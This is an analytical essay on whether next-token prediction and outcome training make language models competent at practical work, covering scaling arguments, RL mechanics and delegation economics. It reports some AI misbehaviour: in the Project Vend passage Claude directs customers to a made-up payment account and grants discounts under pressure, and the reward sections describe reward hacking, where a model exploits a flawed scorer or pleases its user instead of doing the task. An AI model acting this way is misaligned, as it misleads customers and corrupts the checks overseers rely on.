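The best argument that prediction could overcome these weaknesses is Gwern's. People's writing depends on logic, cause and effect, physical objects and other people's motives. A model begins with the easy regularities, and as it exhausts them, the only way left to reduce the loss is to learn the hard ones. His rough figures for English text are:

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
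|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| As much as a human predictor | about 0.7 |

On this view, a model may still learn to make decisive choices even though they account for little of its loss at first. Once it has learned spelling, grammar and style, those choices make up most of the loss that remains. Gwern writes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares this to human lives, in which one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison, so a small average improvement can matter a great deal if it affects the right decisions.

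A model could not learn to predict text as well as a person does by memorising it. When there are only a few sums to predict, storing the answers may take less space than storing a general method of addition. But the internet contains far too many sums for that, and eventually the simplest model that predicts them all is one that can add. Gwern expects the same to happen with reasoning. He asks on what grounds anyone could deny that a model understood if it could continue any text as well as a person, including an argument, a tutorial or an exam.

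The argument also applies to practical work. If prompted with the records of an unusually well-run shop, a model that predicted text perfectly could continue them, and to do so it would have to make the decisions a good shopkeeper would make.

Gwern himself gave several reasons for doubt. There might not be enough text to teach the subtler skills, or models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that scaling was working, but he knew of nobody who had predicted its abilities or could say what the next reduction in loss would bring.

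nost accepted most of this. He agreed that loss would keep falling, that it might fall all the way to the true unpredictability of text, and that a model which mastered every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. He denied that anyone had shown this would happen fast enough to matter. The important abilities might need ten times the compute or 10^100 times, and they might all lie in a last sliver of loss too small to measure. By Gwern's own extrapolation, cutting GPT-3's loss by a further 30% or so would take about a thousand times its compute.

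nost also expected larger models to be more reliable at what small ones could already do, without becoming smart in any new way. By the time he published the draft, he no longer fully endorsed it, and he had added a note about early BIG-Bench results in which two tasks improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. Today's much more capable models don't settle the dispute, because they have had a great deal of training besides prediction. Gwern's argument is convincing about where a perfect predictor would end up. nost's objection is that it gives no timetable, and nobody has answered that from the loss alone.

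Even a very good predictor would still have two of the five weaknesses. It would repeat popular mistakes unless prompted for something better, and its parameters would stop updating when training ended. Changes to the setup or to later training could fix both, even if the loss fell no further.

### Practice, or a better way to learn

Reed argues not only that text is inadequate, but that nobody gets good at solving problems without access to those problems. For most work, he says, the only source of them is slow contact with the world. He was responding to the idea that AI systems could automate AI research inside a data centre, improve one another rapidly, and become able to do almost anything.

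Reed thinks simulated practice would not be enough, partly because the systems could not tell whether they were improving. He cites a finding on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software, that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The other reason is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Whether customers will want a product depends on choices they have not yet made, so no simulator can contain the answer. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game for which he prepares elaborate strategies that become useless within minutes of playing real opponents.

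Forethought replies that this confuses a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a network to master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also worked for images, sound and robot control. As Yudkowsky argued, human brains can also learn sciences they did not evolve for. If AI systems invented a method that learned as much from each example as people do, it would probably work on real jobs, even if it was developed entirely on digital tasks. The systems could develop the method on mathematics and code, check whether it transferred to accounting software or a video game, and keep the versions that did.

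Such a method would still need real data, but much less of it. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of recorded experience per job. It expects some companies to refuse to share what they know, but guesses that AI would still learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid improvement in AI research. It also accepts that a shortage of suitable data might delay the automation of AI research.

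Both sides therefore agree that AI needs data from real work. They disagree about how much it needs and whether anyone can find a better learning method without it. Reed doubts that anyone could compare methods in a data centre without a sufficiently varied set of real problems. Forethought thinks digital tasks are already varied enough.

Forethought's examples show that learning methods can transfer widely, but they are weaker evidence about speed. AlphaZero learned each game by playing itself in a perfect simulation with an exact score, and a shop has neither. The method that would learn from a few months of recordings does not yet exist. If Reed is right, AI should gain practical skills one field at a time, as companies put it to work and collect the results. If Forethought is right, many fields that had seen little progress could become learnable at about the same time.

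### What tests of practical work can show

A clean test would compare a base model with a version of it that has had outcome training, using the same practical task and the same tools. The best-known tests instead use commercial models that have had several kinds of training. If such a model fails, its base model would probably have failed too, unless the later training did harm. But success doesn't show whether pretraining alone would have been enough.

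The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at release passed on 2.5% of the projects, or about six, far fewer than its scores on exams and coding tests would have suggested.

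That gap is evidence that skill with text does not automatically become skill at paid work, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. Many of the projects involve images, sound or three-dimensional design, so a model could fail because it interprets images poorly, because it lacks the right software, or because one bad file ruins an otherwise good delivery. The pass mark is also strict, so an agent could improve a great deal before its score moved. Developers have replaced the models behind the 2025 figure several times since, so the figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

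Project Vend comes closer to a real-world objective. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In a second phase, reported that December, newer models with better business software and stricter procedures mostly stopped making losses, although staff could still persuade them to consider foolish deals.

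Some of these failures seem to have the causes described above, particularly the repeated discounts, which a person would probably have stopped after seeing the accounts. But Anthropic suspected that the model gave in so easily because it had been trained, after pretraining, to be a helpful assistant. A base model might have failed differently. The improvement is also hard to attribute to any one cause, because the models, tools and procedures all changed. One shop is also a very small sample, and its customers enjoy testing it.

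Very little text records how much force to use on a jar lid, but a robot that drops the jar reveals little about text prediction, because the models that control robots also train on images and recorded movements. The robot may have had too few demonstrations or a poor sense of touch. It is reasonable to expect Levine's plan for robots to learn on the job to help close the gap, but the plan doesn't show how large the gap is.

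### From near zero to most of the marks in six months

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve every game. It tests several of the weaknesses described here because the games are new, little has been written about how to play them, and a player can't make progress without learning from the results of its own actions.

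When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the Foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and a game, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

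Anyone who concluded in March that these models could not learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong within six months. The test had almost no earlier history, so AI Impacts' method cannot measure the rise in years. The cause of the rise is also unclear from the scores, because the models came from different developers and some of the gain may have come from practice on similar games. All the models had also been trained well beyond pretraining, so the result is not evidence that predicting text would have been enough.

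The difference between Astra's two scores is easier to interpret, because both come from the same model on the same date. Better handling of the context added 37 percentage points, so the model already had much of the ability it seemed to lack with the standard harness. The Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, which is sensible for measuring progress between them. The higher score is the relevant one for someone who wants the games solved, and it was reached without a new training run.

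Games of this kind are still much easier to learn from than a shop. A wrong move does little harm, its effect appears at once, and the player can try again. A shopkeeper may wait weeks to find out whether a price was too high, and by then other things will have changed.

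## What happens when a model is trained on real outcomes

A model can play a short game thousands of times and learn from its own results, even if nobody has ever written about the game. In outcome training, the model repeatedly attempts a task, a program or a judge scores each result, and the training procedure makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but it must occasionally produce one by itself, because the procedure can reinforce only what the model has done.

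### Attempt, score, reinforce

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a common version of the procedure, GRPO, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes a group of 16 answers, and each answer gets a reward r. GRPO then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87 and the others each get −0.26. If none is right, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *What Can You Do When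 You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that a model that never succeeds therefore keeps the same parameters, however long it trains.

### The first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
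| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

All four of these models would most likely score zero on an ordinary test of a hundred questions. In training, though, the last would almost certainly get some reward to learn from, while the first would almost certainly get none. A modest difference in per-step success can produce this gap. On a 20-step task, a base model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising its per-step success rate to 63% makes that about once in 10,000, so a smooth improvement in pretraining can determine whether outcome training gets started.

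But one success is rarely enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes it takes in a world they had built. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a player removes obstacles with one of two tools. For example, a key usually opens a locked chest, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often players in the training games switched tools at that point, then gave the models outcome training.

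When players had switched in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Training cut the small probability the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. Across 210 runs at all levels of rarity, 138 did not learn to switch on any of the nine kinds of obstacle tested, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 learned to switch on some.

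The best predictor of whether a run learned to switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the researchers could calculate before training. An S-curve fitted to 400 runs puts the chance of learning at 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. The same number of attempts works better when split into more groups, because a second winning switch in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned to switch when each group had four attempts, but only one of ten did when each group had 256.

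A larger training budget could also make learning succeed where it had failed. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models that had seen the switch in 1 of 232 decisions four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted from the count. Steady growth in either the base model's success rate or the training budget can therefore make the difference between a run that learns nothing and one that learns everything. The figure of 35 applies only to this world and training recipe. The largest model had 85 million parameters, and nobody has tested the count on a large pretrained model.

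### Why success stays near zero and then climbs

Even when a model does succeed now and then, it improves slowly at first. Suppose it has only two choices, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0, and that a single parameter θ sets the probability p of the right one:

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent moves θ at a speed proportional to that slope. Each small change in θ then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the same factor enters twice:

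dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)²

The constant η is the speed of training. When p is small, rare successes slow learning in two ways. The model seldom gets one, and each one barely changes p. The last factor is then close to 1, and solving the equation gives

p(t) ≈ p₀ / (1 − ηp₀t)

where p₀ is the success rate at the start. The denominator approaches zero as t approaches 1/(ηp₀), so the wait before take-off is roughly proportional to 1/p₀. The table uses the full equation with η = 1.

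| Success rate at the start | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 27 |

The model's success rate only doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, in the first 500 units of training. A developer who saw this would have little reason to expect the rate to reach 90% after another 530 or so.

Suppose two base models start with success rates of 0.01% and 0.1%, and both get 2,000 units of outcome training. The weaker model finishes at 0.0125% and the stronger one at 99.9%, though they started only 0.09 percentage points apart.

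Anything that raises the initial success rate helps the model start improving sooner. A developer can start with easier tasks that teach some of the same skills, or give partial credit so that some failed attempts score higher than others. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, mixing in easier examples got training started where other methods had failed.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, should also help, because it enlarges the advantage of a rare success. With very large groups, the wait falls from about 1/p₀ to about 2/√p₀, or from 10,000 units to 200 for a model that starts with a success rate of 1 in 10,000. With groups of 16, the gain is much smaller, because the division makes the advantage of a lone success only about four times as large and has no effect on a group with no success. In practice, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that runs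 with this division needed about one and a half times as many successful groups as runs without it. Their optimiser already rescaled each update, which may have cancelled the benefit.

### A long wait in a real language model

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed a similar curve in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They based programming problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, and wrote them in a new syntax that no model could have seen. In one set of problems, the program had to accept a robot only if its tape contained a given sequence of colours. The model failed all 128 attempts at each of these problems.

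The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for programs that passed every test case. When it was rewarded for the share of test cases passed, it improved somewhat but stalled after about 100 training steps, with almost no complete solutions. This still raised its success rate above zero. When the researchers went back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts, and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

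They call this grokking, although the model, unlike the networks in the original supervised experiments, had not first memorised its training tasks. The two-choice equation produces the same long plateau and rapid rise without any hidden change inside the network. The shape of the curve alone is therefore no evidence of a sudden insight, though the equation doesn't show what happened inside Qwen3-4B.

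Sun and colleagues made the climb start earlier by showing the model its previous successes, but this also made the climb slower. Telling the model which test cases it had failed also made the climb start earlier, but made training less stable. Easier problems helped only if they resembled the target. Practice at recognising patterns in the tape led to near-complete success, while practice on equally hard problems that treated the colours as binary digits led to almost none. On a harder set of problems, partial credit didn't work either, and the model fully solved none of them.

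Progress looks smoother when a developer trains on a mixture of problems. In *PRISM* (2026), the pass rate of a model with 8 billion parameters rose steadily on code problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts before outcome training. These problems could have had very different starting pass rates, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time fails 16 times in a row in 44% of cases. If some problems start at 5% and others at 0.05%, their pass rates climb at different times, and the average can rise gradually even though each problem goes from unsolved to solved quickly.

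### From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Changing a language model's objective already had a large effect in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers that people had written or collected. They then trained a second model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in a final stage of reinforcement learning.

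People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Since better prompting could recover part of the gain, some of it was latent ability. The reward was a prediction of what people would like, not a check on whether the answer worked, so this was more a forerunner of outcome training than an example of it. But it fits the toy model of switched selection well, because usefulness had improved slowly as a by-product of prediction, and training for it directly made more difference than a hundredfold increase in size.

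DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, using mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. It saw no worked solutions during this training. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

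The model began to improve without a long wait, as one would expect given that it could already solve about one problem in six. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a marked jump in both the score and the length of the answers at step 8,200, but the immediate cause was that DeepSeek had doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at that step.

DeepSeek also had failures that suggest a threshold in the base model. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, while models of 32 billion and more improved substantially. Size can't be the whole explanation, because *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists a 7-billion-parameter model, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, that scored 56.4% on the same exam. DeepSeek itself reached 22.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, compared with 7.9% for that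 model's ordinary instruction-tuned version. What a base model has learned seems to matter more than its size. DeepSeek's own base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Does the training create ability or expose it?

A model whose score rises from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems or become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, tried to tell these apart by giving base models and their outcome-trained versions many attempts at each problem. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

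The researchers were looking for a pattern like the one in this invented example. A base model can solve 80 out of 100 problems, but each attempt at one of those 80 succeeds only 5% of the time. After outcome training, the model succeeds 90% of the time on 60 problems and never on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54 |
| 10 | 32 | 60 |
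| 27 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. The researchers concluded that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already produce, and that it left them unable to solve some problems the base models could solve.

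The Manufactoria result is the clearest reply, because Qwen3-4B went from no solutions in 128 attempts per problem to nearly complete success. Its initial success rate may not have been zero, since failing 128 times on each of 100 problems is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 4,000. But if there were any such rare successes, training with all-or-nothing rewards didn't produce them, so the warm-up contributed something that a practical amount of sampling could not.

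Other replies are weaker. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), outcome training gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a lead that persisted up to 16 attempts, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. But in the invented example, the base model would need more than 16 attempts to catch up. Results from small models also call for caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several outcome-trained versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a robust improvement in only one. It did not reproduce another version's reported gains of 10% to 15%.

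Both sides can be right about different training runs. In the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, training with too few successful groups only strengthened the model's existing habit, while training with enough of them taught it a skill that generalized. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points.

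Exposing an ability the model already has can be as valuable in practice as creating a new one, as in Byrnes's example of the proof. A base model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is useful only if somebody can easily recognise the successful attempt, as a program can with a formal proof. Nobody can run the same shop a hundred times and keep the profitable version, so raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 90% is a practical gain even if pass@100 falls.

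### How the gains scale with compute

Outcome training can produce sudden gains on one kind of problem and still give slow returns overall. Ord argued in October 2025 that outcome training scales poorly. In charts OpenAI published for o1, a hundredfold increase in outcome-training compute raised the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. The same increase in the compute o1 used to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%.

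Ord took the straight lines on these charts to be the middle of S-curves. If the curves are logistic, his figures imply that ten times as much outcome training doubles the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), while ten times as much thinking quadruples them. On a later OpenAI chart, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold, which fits the doubling rule closely. The table applies the rule to two starting scores.

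| Outcome-training compute | Starting at 20% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 33% | 2% |
| 100 | 50% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 14% |

These gains are gradual, but the model may still learn individual problems abruptly. The wait before take-off is proportional to 1/p₀, where p₀ is the starting success rate on a problem, so with ten times the training the model can learn problems that started with a tenth of the success rate. If the starting rates of an exam's problems are spread over many orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in training adds another batch of learned problems, and the total score rises smoothly.

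Outcome training can be scaled up quickly at first because it starts with so little compute. When it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could increase it tenfold and use only about 9% more compute in total. Once the two use equal amounts, as xAI suggested they did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A new training objective can therefore bring several years' worth of scaling in a short time, after which each further gain takes much more compute. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would take about a million times as much outcome training.

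That estimate is based on limited evidence, since the o1 charts had no numbers on their horizontal axes and most of the data comes from one company and one exam. Ord also thinks outcome training helped mainly by letting models make good use of longer reasoning, but on harder tasks longer reasoning doesn't make up for a weaker model. In METR's tests, GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5's exceeded two hours. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 came after Ord wrote, so progress didn't slow on every test, but developers haven't published how much of that rise came from outcome training.

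### Why a shop is harder to train on than an exam

DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced 512 answers at each of its 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. If each attempt required running a shop for a month, a developer with 1,000 shops would need about 440 years to make as many. Even in software engineering, evaluating each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little outcome training, which it said was why its final model, R1, had not improved much on such work.

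Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable. A thousand agents can each try to fix an identical copy of a faulty program, but they can't all practise buying the same item on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason models had been slower to learn to use ordinary websites than to write code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. Developers can build copies of websites for agents to practise on, and AI systems may soon do much of that work, but no one can build a copy of an election or a court case that responds as the real one would.

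Long attempts also make rewards less informative per token. A pass or fail conveys at most one bit about an attempt, whether it took a hundred tokens or a million, and less than a tenth of a bit on average if only 1% of attempts pass. Training has to spread that signal over every choice the model made. If a shop run by the model fails after 5,000 decisions, the result doesn't show whether the prices, the suppliers or the opening hours caused the failure.

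The model may also find a way to earn the reward without doing the task. The two-choice equation suggests why this is hard to avoid. Suppose a model produces a real solution once in 10,000 attempts, and a trick that the scoring program wrongly accepts once in 100. Considered separately, the trick's frequency would rise sharply after about 100 units of training, and the real solution's after about 10,000. Once the model earns the reward with the trick on every attempt, all the attempts in a group get the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal toward the real solution.

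*DeepSeek-R1* reports that this problem was worst when another model supplied the reward. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules for mathematics and code. It had no such rules for general requests, so it trained on predicted preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more of this training could lead the model to exploit the reward. Most real-world objectives present the same difficulty. A shop's profit is easy to count, but a model can raise this month's figure by neglecting maintenance or misleading customers.

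### From short tasks to long ones

Developers could avoid slow and costly attempts at long tasks if skills learned on short tasks carried over. There is some reason to hope they would, because practice on ten-step tasks that raised the per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% would also raise success on hundred-step tasks from 37% to 90%.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks early agents got their ability this way. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he discusses Deep Research, an OpenAI product that may generate millions of tokens to answer one query. OpenAI said it had trained the system on tasks that required a web browser and programming tools. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the individual steps more robust, while prompting and longer running times combined them into longer work. He was somewhat pessimistic about rewarding the result of a task that takes hours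 or days, partly because robotics researchers, who face similar problems, don't get their best results that way.

The calculation fails if a long task needs a skill that short ones never require. A ten-minute task gives a model no practice at deciding which of last week's notes to trust, or at abandoning a plan after three days. Patel cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that models can get worse when used with longer contexts than they had in training. This is only indirect evidence, because Amodei was talking about context length rather than planning. Good results on tasks of one, ten and a hundred minutes would make success at a thousand minutes more likely, but how far the pattern continues has to be tested.

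### Would thousands of environments produce general competence?

Patel thinks the AI companies' main bet is that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated environments will teach them general skills, such as recovering from errors and making progress on a vague assignment. Those skills would work in settings that no developer had simulated, including businesses and political campaigns.

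Training on many environments at once could produce a very broad jump. In the puzzle world, success on any kind of obstacle helped the model learn to switch when it met any other kind. Suppose that checking its own work would help a model in 1,000 environments, each expected to produce only 0.05 successful groups. Training in any one of them would almost certainly teach the model nothing. Together they would be expected to produce 50 successful groups, more than the 35 that gave even odds in the puzzle world, and the skill could then appear in all of them at once. This happens only if the environments share the skill. If each requires something different, the model will improve on them one by one or not at all, and average progress will look gradual.

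So far, outcome training has transferred unevenly. The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with more conventional training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 |
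| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 |

The training helped with science questions, which, like mathematics problems, have a definite answer that the model can reason towards. It made almost no difference to the model's ability to fix software, even though the training included programming problems. Some of the gap on the last two tests is probably because only V3 had learned to follow instructions. But R1-Zero also followed instructions worse than the base model, which scored 58.6.

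Sun and colleagues tested transfer more systematically by training a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on basic problems, the model passed 50% to 75% of slightly harder ones, but less than 10% of the hardest. It solved a surprising 60% to 70% of problems with combinations it had not practised, such as a moving container with gravity. Its pass rate stayed near zero on problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as finding motions that repeat perfectly.

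These results suggest that skills transfer when a new task reuses steps the model has practised, but rarely when it requires a new approach. Each experiment covered only a few domains, so the results don't refute the companies' bet. Fewer tasks will be wholly unfamiliar to a model that has practised in thousands of environments, and it might also learn how to approach unfamiliar ones. Nobody has published a controlled test at that scale, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim either way.

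Patel thinks the bet needs to succeed only in part, because a reasonably competent model could then learn on the job, as in Levine's plan for robots. He imagines a model that works on a project for a week and gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. After a thumbs-up, the developer would train the model to make the same predictions without its record of the week as it makes with it. This would provide a signal at every token instead of one bit for the whole week, and would need no simulator. It would work only if the model had learned the right lessons during the week. A model could also still get a thumbs-up by pleasing its user instead of doing the job well.

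## When better performance crosses a threshold of practical value

Outcome training can raise a model's success rate, but whether anyone uses the model depends on what the alternatives cost. A model that gets 90% of its attempts right may be worth using to write product descriptions but too unreliable to file tax returns. An improvement of a few percentage points can make a model worth using for a task where it previously wasn't.

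### What a check is worth

Suppose a person does a task for $100 and always gets it right. An AI attempt costs $5. Checking the result costs $45 and catches every failure, after which the person does the task for the usual $100. A failure that nobody notices costs $1,000. If p is the model's success rate, the expected costs are

AI with checking: 5 + 45 + 100(1 − p)

AI without checking: 5 + 1,000(1 − p)

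Delegating a task and checking the result is cheaper than paying the person once the success rate, p, exceeds 50%. Each failure that a check catches saves $900, the difference between the cost of an unnoticed failure and the person's fee. At a success rate of 95%, one task in 20 fails, so a check saves $45 on average, exactly what it costs. Above 95%, a check costs more than it saves on average.

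| Success rate | Person alone | AI with checking | AI without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $100 | $110 | $605 |
| 50% | $100 | $100 | $505 |
| 80% | $100 | $70 | $205 |
| 95% | $100 | $55 | $55 |
| 99% | $100 | $51 | $15 |

A buyer who always picks the cheapest option saves nothing until the AI's success rate passes 50%, then $1 a task for each further percentage point, and $10 a point above 95%. The saving grows faster past each threshold but never jumps, while the amount of work the buyer hands over jumps at both. At 50%, the AI goes from attempting none of the tasks to attempting all of them, though the buyer saves nothing yet. At 95%, spending on people drops from $50 a task (the check, plus an occasional repair) to zero. The total cost stays at $55 a task because about 50 failures in every thousand tasks now go unnoticed, up from none, and their cost offsets the drop.

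Steady technical progress can therefore produce uneven savings. Suppose the failure rate halves every year.

| Year | Failure rate | Cheapest option | Cost per task | Saving on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | person | $100 | |
| 1 | 40% | AI with checking | $90 | $10 |
| 2 | 20% | AI with checking | $70 | $20 |
| 3 | 10% | AI with checking | $60 | $10 |
| 4 | 5% | AI, checked or not | $55 | $5 |
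| 5 | 2.5% | AI without checking | $30 | $25 |
| 6 | 1.25% | AI without checking | $17.50 | $12.50 |

Someone who watched only the savings would think in year 4 that progress was running out, then see a gain five times as large the next year. By AI Impacts' measure, that gain is a four-year discontinuity, noticeable but well below the ten-year threshold.

The thresholds depend on these costs. If an unnoticed failure costs $10,000, checking is worthwhile until the AI's success rate reaches about 99.5%. If a check costs $90, nearly as much as doing the work, checking is never worthwhile, and the buyer goes straight from using no AI to using it unsupervised at 90.5%. Sudden shifts to unsupervised AI are therefore most likely in work that is about as hard to check as to do. Because the thresholds vary widely between tasks, total delegation across an economy could still grow gradually.

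The distinction between value and delegation also holds in a much larger model of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that firms switch a task from people to machines when the two cost the same. They conclude that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and that the gain comes afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. That estimate is shaky because the draft is preliminary and the economists used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it.

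This depends on performance approaching the threshold gradually. If one release takes a model from 40% to 97% in the delegation example, the buyer's cost falls from $100 to $35 at once. Such a jump could happen if a network learns a skill abruptly or a long task quickly becomes feasible.

### The last part to automate

Many products need every part done well. Economists often study them with the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, the qualities of the parts multiply, as success rates do in a long chain of steps, so one bad part can ruin an otherwise excellent product. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows most of a recipe.

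Bottlenecks in speed work in a similar way. Suppose a worker needs ten hours to make a product, one for each of ten tasks, and AI takes over the tasks one by one and does them almost instantly. With five tasks automated, the worker can make twice as many products as before. With eight automated, the worker can make five times as many, and with nine, ten times as many. Automating the tenth removes the limit that the worker's time places on output.

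That assumes the worker can spend the spare hours on the remaining parts. If each part has its own specialist and nobody can do anyone else's job, automating nine of the ten parts saves the firm nine wages but doesn't raise output, because the tenth specialist works no faster than before.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same logic to the whole economy. In their model, total output stays finite even with unlimited amounts of most tasks, because people have to do the rest. If historical patterns of automation continue, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in about 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last tasks holding production back. The model isn't credible at the point where incomes become infinite. Its more useful result is that growth accelerates mildly for decades before it explodes.

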